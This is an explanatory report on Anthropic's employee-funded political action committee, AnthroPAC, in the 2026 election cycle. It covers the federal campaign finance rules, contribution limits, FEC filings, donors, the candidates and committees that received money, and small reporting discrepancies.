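# AnthroPAC's contributions to federal candidates and parties in the 2026 election cycle

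## What AnthroPAC is and what it was meant to do

AnthroPAC is the political action committee (PAC) of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic registered it with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, on April 3, 2026, seven months before the midterm elections. The PAC collects money from Anthropic employees and gives it to House and Senate candidates, party committees and other PACs. The tracker *AnthroPAC* (2026), which the AI news outlet Transformer builds from FEC filings, showed $198,250 in contributions to candidates as of December 1, 2026.

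That is a small sum next to the tens of millions of dollars that other AI-related groups raised for the same elections. It is also unusually easy to trace, because the law requires a PAC to report where its money went. News reports at the launch said AnthroPAC aimed to give to both parties and to back people who work on AI policy.

### How a corporate PAC works

Federal law forbids a corporation to give its own money to a candidate for federal office. It may instead sponsor a "separate segregated fund", the legal name for a corporate PAC, which keeps its money in a bank account apart from the company's treasury. According to FEC guidance, the sponsor may pay to set up the fund, run it and raise money for it, so every dollar that employees give can go to politics. The company may not add treasury money to those contributions. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* explains that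 a company also may not repay its employees for what they gave, through bonuses or otherwise. Foreign nationals may not contribute.

The same guidance allows the sponsor to control the fund. Employees decide whether to give to AnthroPAC, but giving does not entitle them to choose the recipients. A check from AnthroPAC to a senator is therefore decent evidence of the company's political strategy but weak evidence of its staff's preferences. Employees who want to pick their own candidates can donate to them directly, and many at Anthropic do.

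A company may solicit contributions at any time from its stockholders, its salaried employees with policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory duties, and the households of both groups. The FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation* counts engineers and lawyers as professionals, so this class probably covers most of the staff at an AI developer. Under the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*, the company may solicit its other employees only twice a year, by writing to them at home, and a custodian must collect the money. The custodian may not tell the company who declined to give, or who gave $50 or less at once or $200 or less over the year. The PAC may not solicit the general public, but it may accept lawful contributions that it did not solicit.

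Unlike a corporate PAC, a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals and companies, but it cannot contribute to candidates. It spends instead on independent expenditures, which are communications that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with the candidate or party. One example is Leading the Future, which technology executives and investors finance to promote lighter regulation of AI. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million in donations, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. To raise that much in a year, a corporate PAC would need 10,000 employees to each give the legal maximum.

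A third vehicle is the advocacy nonprofit, known as a 501(c)(4) after the section of the tax code that covers it. One example is Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and is partly funded by Anthropic. Axios (2026) described it as tied to three super PACs. Such a group may spend freely on issues, but tax rules don't allow its primary activity to be supporting or opposing candidates. Practitioners usually take this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on that activity. It generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, whereas AnthroPAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year.

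### Why a federal contractor may sponsor one

Anthropic has done business with the US government, which complicates its political giving. Its best-known contract was a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon canceled it in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

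Federal contractors are subject to a separate ban under *Part 115—Federal Contractors* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A contractor may not contribute, directly or indirectly, to any party, political committee or federal candidate, "or to any person for any political purpose or use". The ban starts when an agency requests proposals or opens negotiations, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations have ended, whichever comes later.

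Part of the contractor ban is redundant for corporations, which already may not give to federal candidates. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* makes this point and concludes that the ban mainly affects partnerships and some limited liability companies. But since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, an ordinary company has been free to pay for independent expenditures, and it can also fund super PACs. A federal contractor can do neither, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* calls it a misconception that *Citizens United* loosened the rules for every corporation.

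The corporate PAC is the exception to the ban. Under section 115.3 of the regulation, a contractor that is a corporation may spend treasury money to establish and administer a separate segregated fund and to solicit contributions to it. Section 115.6 allows the contractor's stockholders, officers and employees to give from their personal assets. The company can therefore pay for the PAC's office and paperwork, while the money that reaches candidates comes from individuals, whom the ban does not cover.

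So AnthroPAC's legality does not depend on whether Anthropic still counted as a contractor on a given day in 2026. That would be hard to determine from the outside while the company was fighting the Pentagon in two courts. The company's gifts to Public First Action are different because they came from its treasury, and Anthropic barred the group from using them to influence federal elections.

### Contribution limits and the October 3 threshold

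An employee may give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 per calendar year. Anthropic founded the PAC in April 2026, in the second year of the two-year election cycle, so $5,000 was the most anyone could give it before the November vote.

How much AnthroPAC may give depends on whether it is a multicandidate committee, a status based on how long a PAC has been registered, how many donors it has and how many candidates it has supported. The figures below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

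| Recipient of the PAC's money | Before multicandidate status | After multicandidate status |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| Another PAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| State, district and local party committees, combined | $10,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 per year | $15,000 per year |
| A national party committee's additional accounts | $132,900 per year | $45,000 per year |

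Primary and general elections count separately, so the total limit for a candidate who runs in both is $7,000 before the change and $10,000 after it. Each party's national committee, Senate campaign committee and House campaign committee has its own limit. The additional accounts pay for conventions, headquarters buildings, and recounts and other legal proceedings.

With the new status, a PAC may give more to candidates but about two thirds less to a national party committee.

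According to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*, a corporate PAC qualifies once it has been on the FEC's register for six months, has received contributions from more than 50 people and has contributed to at least five federal candidates. Six months from April 3 is October 3, 2026, one month before election day. A new PAC can skip the wait if it is affiliated with an older one that already qualifies, but AnthroPAC had no such affiliate because it was Anthropic's first employee-funded PAC, according to The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026).

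AnthroPAC would soon have met the other two tests. It had raised $403,937 by October 14, which requires at least 81 donors giving a maximum of $5,000 each, and it has given to dozens of candidates.

The higher candidate limit and the lower party limits apply once a PAC meets all the tests. Its treasurer then has 10 days to file a notice, Form 1M, and the PAC must give each candidate it supports written notice of its status. Anyone checking whether a particular October contribution was legal needs to know whether it was made before or after the PAC met the tests.

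All the payments to parties and other PACs on Transformer's tracker date from June 29 to September 30, before AnthroPAC could have qualified as a multicandidate committee. It could therefore have given $44,300 to each of the parties' four congressional campaign committees. It gave each of them $15,000, the most a multicandidate committee may give in a year.

One person may give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, however many candidates the PAC supports. An employee may also give $3,500 per election directly to a candidate, and those donations don't count toward the $5,000. The Washington Examiner confused the two limits when it wrote that employees could donate "up to $5,000 per candidate for the 2026 election cycle". The Hill, on the day of the launch, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) both correctly reported the cap as $5,000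 per person per year.

### The registration, and a committee with almost the same name

AnthroPAC's FEC number is C00946111. Allison Rossi signed the statement of organization, the form that creates a committee. The Examiner described Rossi as the treasurer of Anthropic, but the form calls for the signature of the committee's treasurer, so Rossi is more likely the treasurer of AnthroPAC.

The form also has a box for PACs that a registered lobbying organization sets up or controls. Anthropic has been such an organization since March 19, 2024, when its *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect. The company now both lobbies members of Congress and sponsors a committee that can contribute to their campaigns, as is common among large corporations.

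The Hill and the Examiner reported that a bipartisan board of directors would oversee the PAC, but neither story names the members or explains how they would choose recipients. Campaign finance law does not require a corporate PAC to have such a board, or even bylaws, and a PAC that has bylaws need not file them unless the FEC asks. Outsiders therefore cannot readily check the board, and the PAC's contributions are a better guide to its partisanship than the board's membership.

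On April 6, three days after Anthropic's filing, John A. Pike filed papers for a different committee called "AnthropPAC", spelled with an extra "p". AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) lists Pike as treasurer and founder and has "none" in the space for a connected organization, where a corporate PAC would enter its sponsor. A note at the end reads, "Please don't make the machines that kill us all." Nothing in the document links the committee to Anthropic. Because the names are so similar, it is safer to search FEC records by committee number, which for AnthropPAC is C00946376.

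### Who promised what

The FEC's form has no field for a committee's political program, so the aims attributed to AnthroPAC come from press reports. These aims have been repeated often, which makes them seem better sourced than they are.

The promise to support both parties has better backing. The Hill reported that only employees would fund the PAC, that their giving would be voluntary and that the PAC was expected to give to "candidates on both sides of the aisle". The story names no source and says only "The Hill has learned". Bloomberg Government reported without qualification that AnthroPAC would donate to candidates from both parties. A few Trump-aligned figures doubted it that same day. By late May the PAC had raised $119,019 and had not chosen any candidates, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which also expected it to give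 to Democrats and Republicans. The article quotes an Anthropic spokesperson about donations that employees make as private citizens, not about the PAC.

There is less evidence for the focus on AI policy. The Hill's story doesn't mention it, and the Examiner describes it in two ways without giving a source. The Examiner says the PAC would support candidates "involved in artificial intelligence policy", and also that it would back those who "align with Anthropic's interests in helping shape federal AI policy". *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026) likewise mentions both candidates "active on AI policy" and candidates who share the company's positions. These are different standards, because a committee chair who writes AI bills that Anthropic dislikes would meet the first but not the second.

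It is even less clear whether the PAC was also meant to help newcomers. Bloomberg Government described the intended recipients as "Washington lawmakers and preferred House and Senate candidates", which could include people not yet in Congress. Oramas went further, writing of "emerging" candidates, again with no named source. Neither The Hill nor the Examiner quotes anyone at Anthropic on the PAC's purpose, so it would be unfair to hold the company to that word. It is still reasonable to ask how much of the money went to people who did not already hold office.

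With those caveats, the reported aims can be put as questions that public records can answer:

1. Did AnthroPAC give comparable amounts to Democrats and Republicans? The answer may differ between dollars and number of recipients, and between candidates and party committees. Giving to both parties is also what one would expect of access-seeking giving, where a company supports officeholders in order to be heard by them, so an even split alone would show little about AI.

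2. Are the recipients more involved in AI policy than other members of Congress? Every member votes on AI bills sooner or later. The test needs something more selective, such as seats on the committees that handle the subject or a record of sponsoring bills on it.

3. Do the recipients agree with Anthropic? The best evidence is their conduct on questions where the company has taken a public side, such as federal preemption, the proposal that a federal law should override state laws on AI.

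4. How many recipients were challengers or candidates for open seats, and how many of the incumbents faced a close race? A PAC that wants to change who sits in Congress has reason to spend on contests that could go either way. A PAC that wants access can give to safe incumbents.

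## What the filings show about money raised and spent

AnthroPAC raised $403,937 between its registration in April and October 14, 2026. It spent $321,669 and had $82,268 left three weeks before the election. These totals and the payments described below come from Transformer's tracker, which compiles FEC data. For a few entries, it matters that the information comes from the tracker rather than directly from the committee's own reports.

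AnthroPAC's receipts minus its spending equal its cash on hand to the dollar, as they should for a new committee that started with nothing. But its individual payments add up to slightly more than the total spending it reported.

### The reports and their schedules

PACs report their finances on Form 3X, the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). In an election year, a PAC can file monthly or quarterly. AnthroPAC appears to have chosen monthly, because Transformer reported in late May that it had raised $119,019, and a quarterly filer that registered in April would have had no financial report on file until July 15. If that total came from the report due on May 20, which covers April, the PAC raised the money in its first four weeks.

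On that assumption, its reports for 2026 are these:

| Due date | Period covered |
|---|---|
| May 20 | April 3–30 |
| 20th of each month, June to October | The previous calendar month |
| October 22 (pre-election report) | October 1–14 |
| December 3 (post-election report) | October 15–November 23 |
| January 31, 2027 (year-end report) | November 24–December 31 |

If AnthroPAC files quarterly, reports due July 15 and October 15 replace the monthly ones, and the last three rows stay the same. Either way, the tracker's totals end with the period covered by the pre-election report. Anything AnthroPAC paid in the final three weeks of the campaign belongs in the report due December 3.

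The first pages of Form 3X give only totals, and the schedules behind them give the details. Schedule A covers receipts. For each itemized donor, meaning one listed by name, it gives an address, employer, occupation, date, amount and running total for the year. Small gifts appear only as a lump sum. Schedule B covers payments and gives the recipient, date, amount and purpose of each. For a contribution to a candidate, it also has boxes for the office sought and the intended election, primary or general.

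The treasurer signs the form to certify that it is true, correct and complete, and false reports carry penalties. Committees can correct a report by filing an amended one.

### Who gave

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page on political giving by the company and its staff, is the best source on AnthroPAC's donors. As of October 17, it listed 384 itemized contributions to the PAC, totaling $360,074. A few people appear twice because their job title or the form of their name changed. Counting each person once gives about 153 donors, roughly three times the number a PAC needs for multicandidate status.

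Fifty-one donors had each given the $5,000 maximum, for a total of $255,000, or 71 percent of the itemized sum. All but one gave it in a single contribution. None of the 51 can give again until January.

Another 83 donors paid in installments. The most common installment was $416, and 27 people had made five such payments, for a total of $2,080 each. Since $416 is almost exactly a twelfth of $5,000, they seem to be spreading the maximum over twelve payments. Installments give the PAC income that doesn't depend on a fundraising drive, though in 2026 they brought in far less than lump sums did.

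Three donors listed their occupation as co-founder. Jack Clark and Samuel McCandlish each contributed $5,000, and Jared Kaplan was on the $416 plan. Chief executive Dario Amodei does not appear among the PAC's itemized donors in that snapshot, although he gave far more to another political group.

Twenty-one donors listed public policy as their job. Two gave the $5,000 maximum and seven had given $2,080. Together, the 21 gave about $29,800, or 8 percent of the itemized money. Research and engineering staff contributed much more. Of the 51 people who gave $5,000, 39 were "members of technical staff", Anthropic's title for most of its researchers and engineers. The rest included a recruiter, two salespeople and a communications employee.

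The itemized sum is $43,863 below the total raised by October 14. Part of the difference is timing, since the October 17 page probably predates the pre-election report and so misses at least the first two weeks of October. Another part is small gifts. Transformer notes that the FEC lists a person's donations only once they total more than $200, so Transformer's figures can undercount small donors.

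The list supports this. Seven donors are listed with four payments of $200 each, and 20 with three payments of $100 each, as would happen if each had made five equal payments and the first $200 had gone unlisted. If so, these 27 people account for $5,400 of the missing money. The remaining $38,000 or so would be later gifts and donations from people whose contributions never totaled more than $200.

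### When the money went out

Transformer reported in late May that the PAC had not yet chosen any candidates. The first dated payment on the tracker is from June 29. Transformer gives dates for payments to party committees and other PACs but not for contributions to candidates, which make up 62 percent of the spending, so the timeline below leaves those contributions out.

| Date (2026) | Payments to parties and other committees | Total |
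|---|---|---|
| June 29 | $15,000 to the NRCC, the House Republicans' campaign committee; $22,500 to five others | $37,500 |
| July 7 | $4,000 to one committee | $4,000 |
| August 6 | $15,000 each to the DSCC and the NRSC, the two parties' Senate committees; $7,000 to two others | $37,000 |
| August 25 | $3,500 each to three committees, including Fongress PAC | $10,500 |
| September 18 | $3,500 to Fongress PAC | $3,500 |
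| September 25 | $15,000 to the DCCC, the House Democrats' committee; $14,500 to four others | $29,500 |
| September 30 | $1,500 to one committee | $1,500 |
| **Total** | | **$123,500** |

AnthroPAC gave more than half of this money in the last week of a quarter. Politicians usually press hardest for donations then, because their campaigns' quarterly reporting periods are about to end, so the timing may reflect those deadlines more than any plan of AnthroPAC's.

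Early tallies of the party payments can be misleading. AnthroPAC gave to the two Senate committees on the same day, but it gave to the House Republicans' committee 88 days before the House Democrats' committee. A tally in early September would have shown $15,000 for the House Republicans' committee and nothing for the House Democrats' committee.

AnthroPAC presumably contributed to the candidates after late May and, if the tracker's list matches the reported spending, did so by October 14. Schedule B would show the exact dates.

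### An $81 discrepancy

The tracker lists $198,250 in contributions to 81 candidates and $123,500 in payments to 20 other committees. These total $321,750, which is $81 more than the $321,669 AnthroPAC reported spending.

The contributions on the tracker's list add up to slightly more than the total spending reported on Form 3X. That total includes operating costs and refunds to donors as well as contributions, so it should be at least as large as the contributions alone. At least one payment on the list must therefore be wrong, canceled or from outside the period.

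The error is probably larger than $81, because no payment on the list is below $1,000 and rounding to whole dollars could not produce a gap of this size. More likely, the list overstates contributions by a larger amount, and other spending that the tracker doesn't itemize offsets all but $81 of the overstatement.

The most likely source of the discrepancy is Fongress PAC, the only committee that appears twice in the table above. Its full name, according to a fundraising registration on file with the FEC (2024), is For Our Nation's Greatness, Resilience, Excellence, Strength, and Security PAC. The tracker lists $3,500 to it on August 25 and another $3,500 on September 18. If only one of these payments went through, the contributions fall to $318,250, and AnthroPAC would have spent $3,419 on other things. That is under 1 percent of what it raised, a plausible amount for bank and card-processing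 fees.

The contribution limits also suggest that only one of the two $3,500 payments went through. A PAC may give another PAC no more than $5,000 a year, and two payments of $3,500 would exceed that by $2,000. A treasurer who replaced a lost or uncashed check would report the same amount twice, a few weeks apart. Committees normally record a voided check as a negative entry, so a tracker that lists only positive amounts would show both checks but not the cancellation. It is less likely that the tracker counted one payment twice, from an original report and its amendment, because the two entries have different dates.

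A difference of this kind could also arise if the tracker overstated the contributions. It could have done so by adding a "memo item", which committees enter on Form 3X for information and leave out of the totals, or by including a payment made after October 14. The tracker's spending total stops at October 14, but its list of candidates was current to December 1. Campaigns must report contributions of $1,000 or more within 48 hours when they arrive in the last weeks before an election, so a late payment could have reached the FEC's data before AnthroPAC reported it. That payment would have to be to a candidate, because all the payments to other committees date from September 30 or earlier. Removing even the smallest candidate payment, $1,000, from the contributions would leave $919 of other spending.

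Refunds cannot explain the gap. If a candidate returned a contribution, AnthroPAC would record the money as a receipt on line 16 of the form, and its spending would stay the same. If AnthroPAC refunded an employee, the refund would count as spending, so less of the spending total could be contributions, and the list would have to overstate contributions by even more.

A canceled payment to Fongress PAC is the best single explanation, because it would account for both the gap and the apparent breach of the $5,000 limit. This is a guess until someone checks Schedule B for August and September. The amounts are too small to affect any conclusion about where AnthroPAC's money went.

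### Risch's $7,500

The other oddity is that the tracker lists $7,500 for Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, more than twice as much as for any other candidate. The next 25 candidates on the list received $3,500 each, the most a new PAC may give a candidate for one election.

Risch's total is $500 more than a PAC without multicandidate status can give a candidate for a primary and a general election combined. It is within the $10,000 limit for a PAC with that status, which AnthroPAC could have had from October 3.

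The combined limit may be too high to use here, though, because AnthroPAC does not seem to have chosen any candidates by Idaho's primary on May 19. After a primary, a PAC can contribute toward it only to help pay off the campaign's remaining debts from that election. For the general election alone, even the higher limit was only $5,000.

The $7,500 to Risch could still be legal. AnthroPAC may have given part of it for primary debts or a future election, and the rest for the general election after October 3. Or one payment may have replaced another, as the entries for Fongress PAC suggest happened there. The tracker links Risch's total to two FEC entries, which fits either explanation. If the true figure were $3,500, like that of the next 25 candidates, the tracker's total would fall by $4,000 and the implied spending on other things would be $3,919. Correcting either Risch's entry or Fongress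 PAC's could therefore close the $81 gap.

A campaign that receives an excessive contribution can fix it within 60 days by refunding the excess or getting the donor's written agreement to count it toward a different election. The tracker's data don't establish that AnthroPAC broke any limit. The date of each payment and the election marked on Schedule B would show whether it did.

Three other Republicans, Representatives Rob Wittman, Bill Huizenga and Tom Emmer, also have two FEC entries each, but each representative's total is $3,500, which is within the limit for a single election.

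### What the filings leave out

Campaign finance reports are good evidence of who paid whom, how much and when, but they reveal little about motive. The purpose given for a payment to a candidate is usually just "contribution", whether the PAC supported the candidate's AI bill, wanted a meeting or bought a ticket to a fundraising breakfast. The reports also don't include the deliberations of the bipartisan board that the Washington Examiner described.

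The filings also don't show which requests AnthroPAC turned down. Members of Congress and their fundraisers routinely ask corporate PACs for money, and a list of refusals would reveal a lot about the PAC's priorities. If a politician's name is missing from the filings, AnthroPAC may have rejected them, never considered them, or planned to give to them after October 14. Some politicians also refuse corporate PAC money on principle, and the filings would not show an offer that a candidate declined before any check was written.

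Reported costs are incomplete too, because the PAC doesn't have to report what Anthropic spends on running it. Nearly all of AnthroPAC's reported spending can therefore consist of contributions. The $321,669 figure measures what politicians and committees received and is a poor measure of what the PAC cost to run.

It is also unclear what the unspent $82,268 was for. AnthroPAC could have paid it out before November 3 or kept it for members of the new Congress, since a PAC may carry money from one election cycle into the next. It could also expect more contributions, because more than 80 employees were paying in installments.

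## Which candidates and committees received the money

AnthroPAC gave $198,250 to 81 candidates, with $87,000 going to 29 senators and $111,250 to 52 House members. Another $123,500 went to 20 party committees, caucus PACs and other political committees. All the candidates already sat in Congress, except possibly a Mike Rogers whose state the tracker doesn't list.

### The 81 candidates

The names, parties and amounts come from Transformer's tracker as of December 1, 2026. A dagger (†) marks senators whose seats were not up for election in 2026.

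| Amount each | Senators | House members |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | James Risch (R-ID) | None |
| $3,500 | Richard Blumenthal† (D-CT), Lisa Blunt Rochester† (D-DE), Maria Cantwell† (D-WA), Martin Heinrich† (D-NM), Mark Kelly† (D-AZ), Ben Ray Luján (D-NM), Bernie Moreno† (R-OH), Patty Murray† (D-WA), Alex Padilla† (D-CA), Jack Reed (D-RI), Brian Schatz† (D-HI), Adam Schiff† (D-CA), Chuck Schumer† (D-NY), Tim Sheehy† (R-MT) | Pete Aguilar (D-CA), Troy Balderson (R-OH), Gus Bilirakis (R-FL), Katherine Clark (D-MA), Tom Emmer (R-MN), Brett Guthrie (R-KY), Bill Huizenga (R-MI), Ted Lieu (D-CA), Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Guy Reschenthaler (R-PA), Rob Wittman (R-VA) |
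| $2,500 | Jim Banks† (R-IN), Ted Budd† (R-NC), Chris Coons (D-DE), Tom Cotton (R-AR), Jon Husted (R-OH), Rick Scott† (R-FL), Mark Warner (D-VA), Raphael Warnock† (D-GA) | Tom Barrett (R-MI), Troy Carter (D-LA), Scott Franklin (R-FL), Russell Fry (R-SC), Pat Harrigan (R-NC), Richard Hudson (R-NC), Brian Mast (R-FL), Gregory Meeks (D-NY), Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), Zach Nunn (R-IA), Bob Onder (R-MO), Frank Pallone (D-NJ), August Pfluger (R-TX), Mike Rogers (probably R-AL) |
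| $2,000 | Bill Hagerty (R-TN), Dave McCormick† (R-PA), Ashley Moody (R-FL), Pete Ricketts (R-NE) | Jim Himes (D-CT), Sam Liccardo (D-CA), Zoe Lofgren (D-CA), Kevin Mullin (D-CA), Adam Smith (D-WA) |
| $1,500 | Mike Rounds (R-SD) | Michael Baumgartner (R-WA), Ami Bera (D-CA), Vicente Gonzalez (D-TX), Marcy Kaptur (D-OH), Darin LaHood (R-IL), Kristen McDonald Rivet (D-MI), Rob Menendez (D-NJ), Jimmy Panetta (D-CA), Derek Tran (D-CA) |
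| $1,250 | None | Herb Conaway (D-NJ), Henry Cuellar (D-TX), Don Davis (D-NC), Raul Ruiz (D-CA), Gabe Vasquez (D-NM) |
| $1,000 | Kevin Cramer† (R-ND) | Rick Crawford (R-AR), Lance Gooden (R-TX), Kevin Hern (R-OK), Erin Houchin (R-IN), Brad Knott (R-NC), Julia Letlow (R-LA), Lisa McClain (R-MI), Rudy Yakym (R-IN) |

Rob Menendez, whom the tracker lists as Robert, is the New Jersey representative and not his father, the former senator.

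AnthroPAC gave 25 candidates $3,500 each, the most it could give a candidate per election until at least October 3. It could legally have given $7,000 each to 12 of them, senators whose seats are up in 2028 or 2030, because they still have both a primary and a general election ahead. Only Risch's total is higher than $3,500, and it may be a reporting error.

### Which Mike Rogers

The tracker shows $2,500 for "Mike Rogers", a Republican. Two Republicans have that name, an Alabama representative who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and a former Michigan representative who ran for that state's open Senate seat in 2026.

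The FEC candidate number attached to the contribution would show which of the two candidates received it. These numbers begin with H for House candidates and S for Senate candidates, and they include the state's abbreviation, which is "AL" for the Alabama representative and "MI" for the Michigan Senate candidate.

Without the number, the evidence favors Rogers of Alabama as the recipient. The other 80 recipients all held seats in Congress, and of the two Rogerses, only the one from Alabama did. AnthroPAC also supported Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Alabama representative's committee, and gave $4,000 to American Security PAC. That PAC appears to be the Alabama representative's leadership PAC, a committee that a politician runs separately from their own campaign. If the money went to Rogers of Michigan instead, he was the only candidate from outside Congress that AnthroPAC supported,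 and he received 1.3 percent of what it gave to candidates.

### Parties, caucuses and leadership PACs

Almost half of the money for other committees went to the four party campaign committees, which received $15,000 each. Six groups linked to congressional caucuses or blocs received a total of $30,000, and nine apparent leadership PACs received another $30,000. The remaining $3,500 went to a joint fundraising committee.

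| Committee | Amount | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| DSCC | $15,000 | Senate Democrats |
| DCCC | $15,000 | House Democrats |
| NRSC | $15,000 | Senate Republicans |
| NRCC | $15,000 | House Republicans |
| New Democrat Coalition Action Fund | $5,000 | Centrist House Democrats |
| ASPIRE PAC | $5,000 | Asian American and Pacific Islander Democrats in Congress |
| Congressional Black Caucus PAC | $5,000 | Black members of Congress, nearly all Democrats |
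| CHC BOLD PAC | $5,000 | Congressional Hispanic Caucus (Democrats) |
| Elect Democratic Women | $5,000 | Democratic women in the House |
| House Conservatives Fund | $5,000 | Republican Study Committee, a conservative House caucus |
| Fongress PAC | $7,000 in two payments, one possibly void | Rep. Vince Fong (R-CA), judging by the name |
| American Security PAC | $4,000 | Probably Rep. Mike Rogers (R-AL) |
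| Wild and Wonderful PAC | $3,500 | Sen. Shelley Moore Capito (R-WV) |
| Alabama First PAC | $3,500 | Probably an Alabama Republican |
| Americans Making Opportunities PAC | $3,500 | Not evident from the name |
| Spike PAC | $3,500 | Not evident from the name |
| Expect More Leadership PAC | $2,500 | Not evident from the name |
| In the Arena PAC | $1,500 | Not evident from the name |
| Winning for America PAC | $1,000 | Not evident from the name |
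| Laurel Lee Victory Fund | $3,500 | Joint fundraising committee for Rep. Laurel Lee (R-FL) |

Leadership PACs often have names that don't identify their sponsors. "Wild and wonderful" is a West Virginia slogan, and "Fongress" is a pun on the congressman's surname, but "Spike" gives no clue. The tracker doesn't list sponsors. The FEC's records do, because a leadership PAC must name its sponsor on its statement of organization. The five PACs with no evident sponsor received $12,000, less than 4 percent of everything AnthroPAC gave.

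A contribution to a leadership PAC doesn't count toward the limit for the same politician's campaign. A company PAC can therefore give to both, as AnthroPAC did with Rogers if both identifications are right. It can also support a lawmaker without giving to their campaign. Neither Capito nor Fong, for example, is among the 81 candidates.

A joint fundraising committee named after Laurel Lee received $3,500, the limit for one candidate in one election. Such a committee collects money for several committees at once and divides it by an agreed formula. Lee isn't among the 81 candidates, but if all of the money was meant for Lee's campaign, AnthroPAC in effect supported 82.

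The caucus groups each received $5,000, the annual maximum. Most of them exist to elect or reelect candidates aligned with their caucus, so some of this money may have reached newcomers whom the groups, not AnthroPAC, chose.

### No money for newcomers

With the possible exception of Rogers, AnthroPAC's own list includes no one from outside Congress, whether challenging a sitting member or running for an open seat. Bloomberg Government's report on the launch had left open the possibility that such candidates would receive money.

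Julia Letlow of Louisiana received only $1,000 from AnthroPAC. She was a sitting member of Congress but a candidate for a new office, and the Clerk of the House's *Running for Other Office* lists her among the representatives seeking a Senate seat. The incumbent in that seat, Bill Cassidy, lost the Republican primary to a challenger backed by President Trump, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026), an Associated Press story.

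Husted and Moody were also unusual because, when AnthroPAC supported them, both were appointed senators running in special elections to keep their seats.

The PAC's late start explains part of the pattern. It had chosen no candidates by late May, when many states had already held their primaries. A newcomer in a safe district usually needs help before the primary, since the winner is nearly certain to win in November. Anthropic's employees did give directly to newcomers, including three Democratic state legislators who ran for the House and received nothing from AnthroPAC. Transformer lists $263,000 for Alex Bores, $202,199 for Scott Wiener and $191,863 for Manny Rutinel.

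Timing can't explain all of it, because AnthroPAC could still have supported many newcomers after the primaries. ABC News reports a record number of open seats in the general election.

The PAC was somewhat more generous to new members of Congress. Nine of its House recipients won their first terms in 2024: Barrett, Baumgartner, Conaway, Harrigan, Knott, Liccardo, McDonald Rivet, Onder and Tran. Together they received $16,250, or 8 percent of the candidate money. One early account of AnthroPAC mentioned "emerging" candidates, a term that might loosely cover these nine.

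Several recipients are party leaders in Congress. Schumer leads the Senate Democrats. Emmer and Clark are their parties' House whips, who count and round up votes, and Aguilar and McClain chair their parties' House caucuses. AnthroPAC's candidate list does not include House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries or Senate Republican leader John Thune.

### Eighteen senators who were not running

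Senators serve six-year terms, and 18 of the 29 AnthroPAC supported were not up for election in 2026. Those 18 received $55,000, or 28 percent of the money AnthroPAC gave to candidates. Eight next face voters in 2028 and the other ten in 2030.

| Recipients | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators not on the 2026 ballot | 18 | $55,000 | $3,056 |
| Senators on the ballot | 11 | $32,000 | $2,909 |
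| House members who won by less than five points in 2024 | 7 | $12,000 | $1,714 |
| Other House members | 45 | $99,250 | $2,206 |

The senators not on the ballot received slightly more on average than those on it. If Risch's $7,500 is an error, the difference is larger, because the average for senators on the ballot falls to $2,450 without him.

In both Ohio and Georgia, AnthroPAC gave more to the senator who wasn't on the 2026 ballot than to the one who was. Moreno, who won his Ohio seat in 2024 and isn't up for reelection until 2030, received $3,500. Husted, who was running to keep the other Ohio seat, received $2,500. In Georgia, AnthroPAC gave $2,500 to Warnock, whose term runs until January 2029, and nothing to Jon Ossoff, the Democrat defending the state's other seat in 2026.

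Giving to a senator between elections is legal and common. The senator's campaign can save the money, spend it on staff and fundraising, or transfer any amount of it to a party committee. The senators could therefore have directed some of AnthroPAC's $55,000 to a 2026 race of their choice.

### Close races

Few of the candidates AnthroPAC gave to had been in close contests. Seven of the House candidates won by less than five percentage points in 2024: Barrett, Davis, Gonzalez, Kaptur, Nunn, Tran and Vasquez. Those margins are only a rough guide to 2026, because California, North Carolina, Ohio and Texas have since redrawn their districts.

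News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026) reports that the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, saw close Senate contests in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, Ohio and Texas. Among Senate candidates in those states, AnthroPAC clearly supported only Husted. It also supported a Mike Rogers, who may have been the candidate from Michigan.

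A broader count makes little difference. It could add Cuellar and McDonald Rivet, who won by less than seven points in 2024; Baumgartner, whose district appears among the battlegrounds in Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026); and Hudson, Knott and Wittman, who lost their seats. With Husted and the first seven, that makes 14 candidates, who received $25,750, or 13 percent of the candidate money. The ten senators who don't face voters until 2030 received more, $29,000.

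AnthroPAC gave $29,250 more to senators with no race than to the contested group. Some other Republicans on the list may also have had hard races in a bad year for their party, but at the average House contribution, it would take about 14 more candidates to close that gap.

### Who won and who lost

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. By November 12, they had flipped 44 House seats and eight Senate seats, while Republicans had flipped three House seats, according to Roll Call.

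The Democrats who received AnthroPAC money won their races. ABC News reports that no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican and that all eight senators who failed to win reelection were Republicans, so Senators Coons, Luján, Reed and Warner kept their seats. Davis held a North Carolina district that Roll Call had tracked as a battleground.

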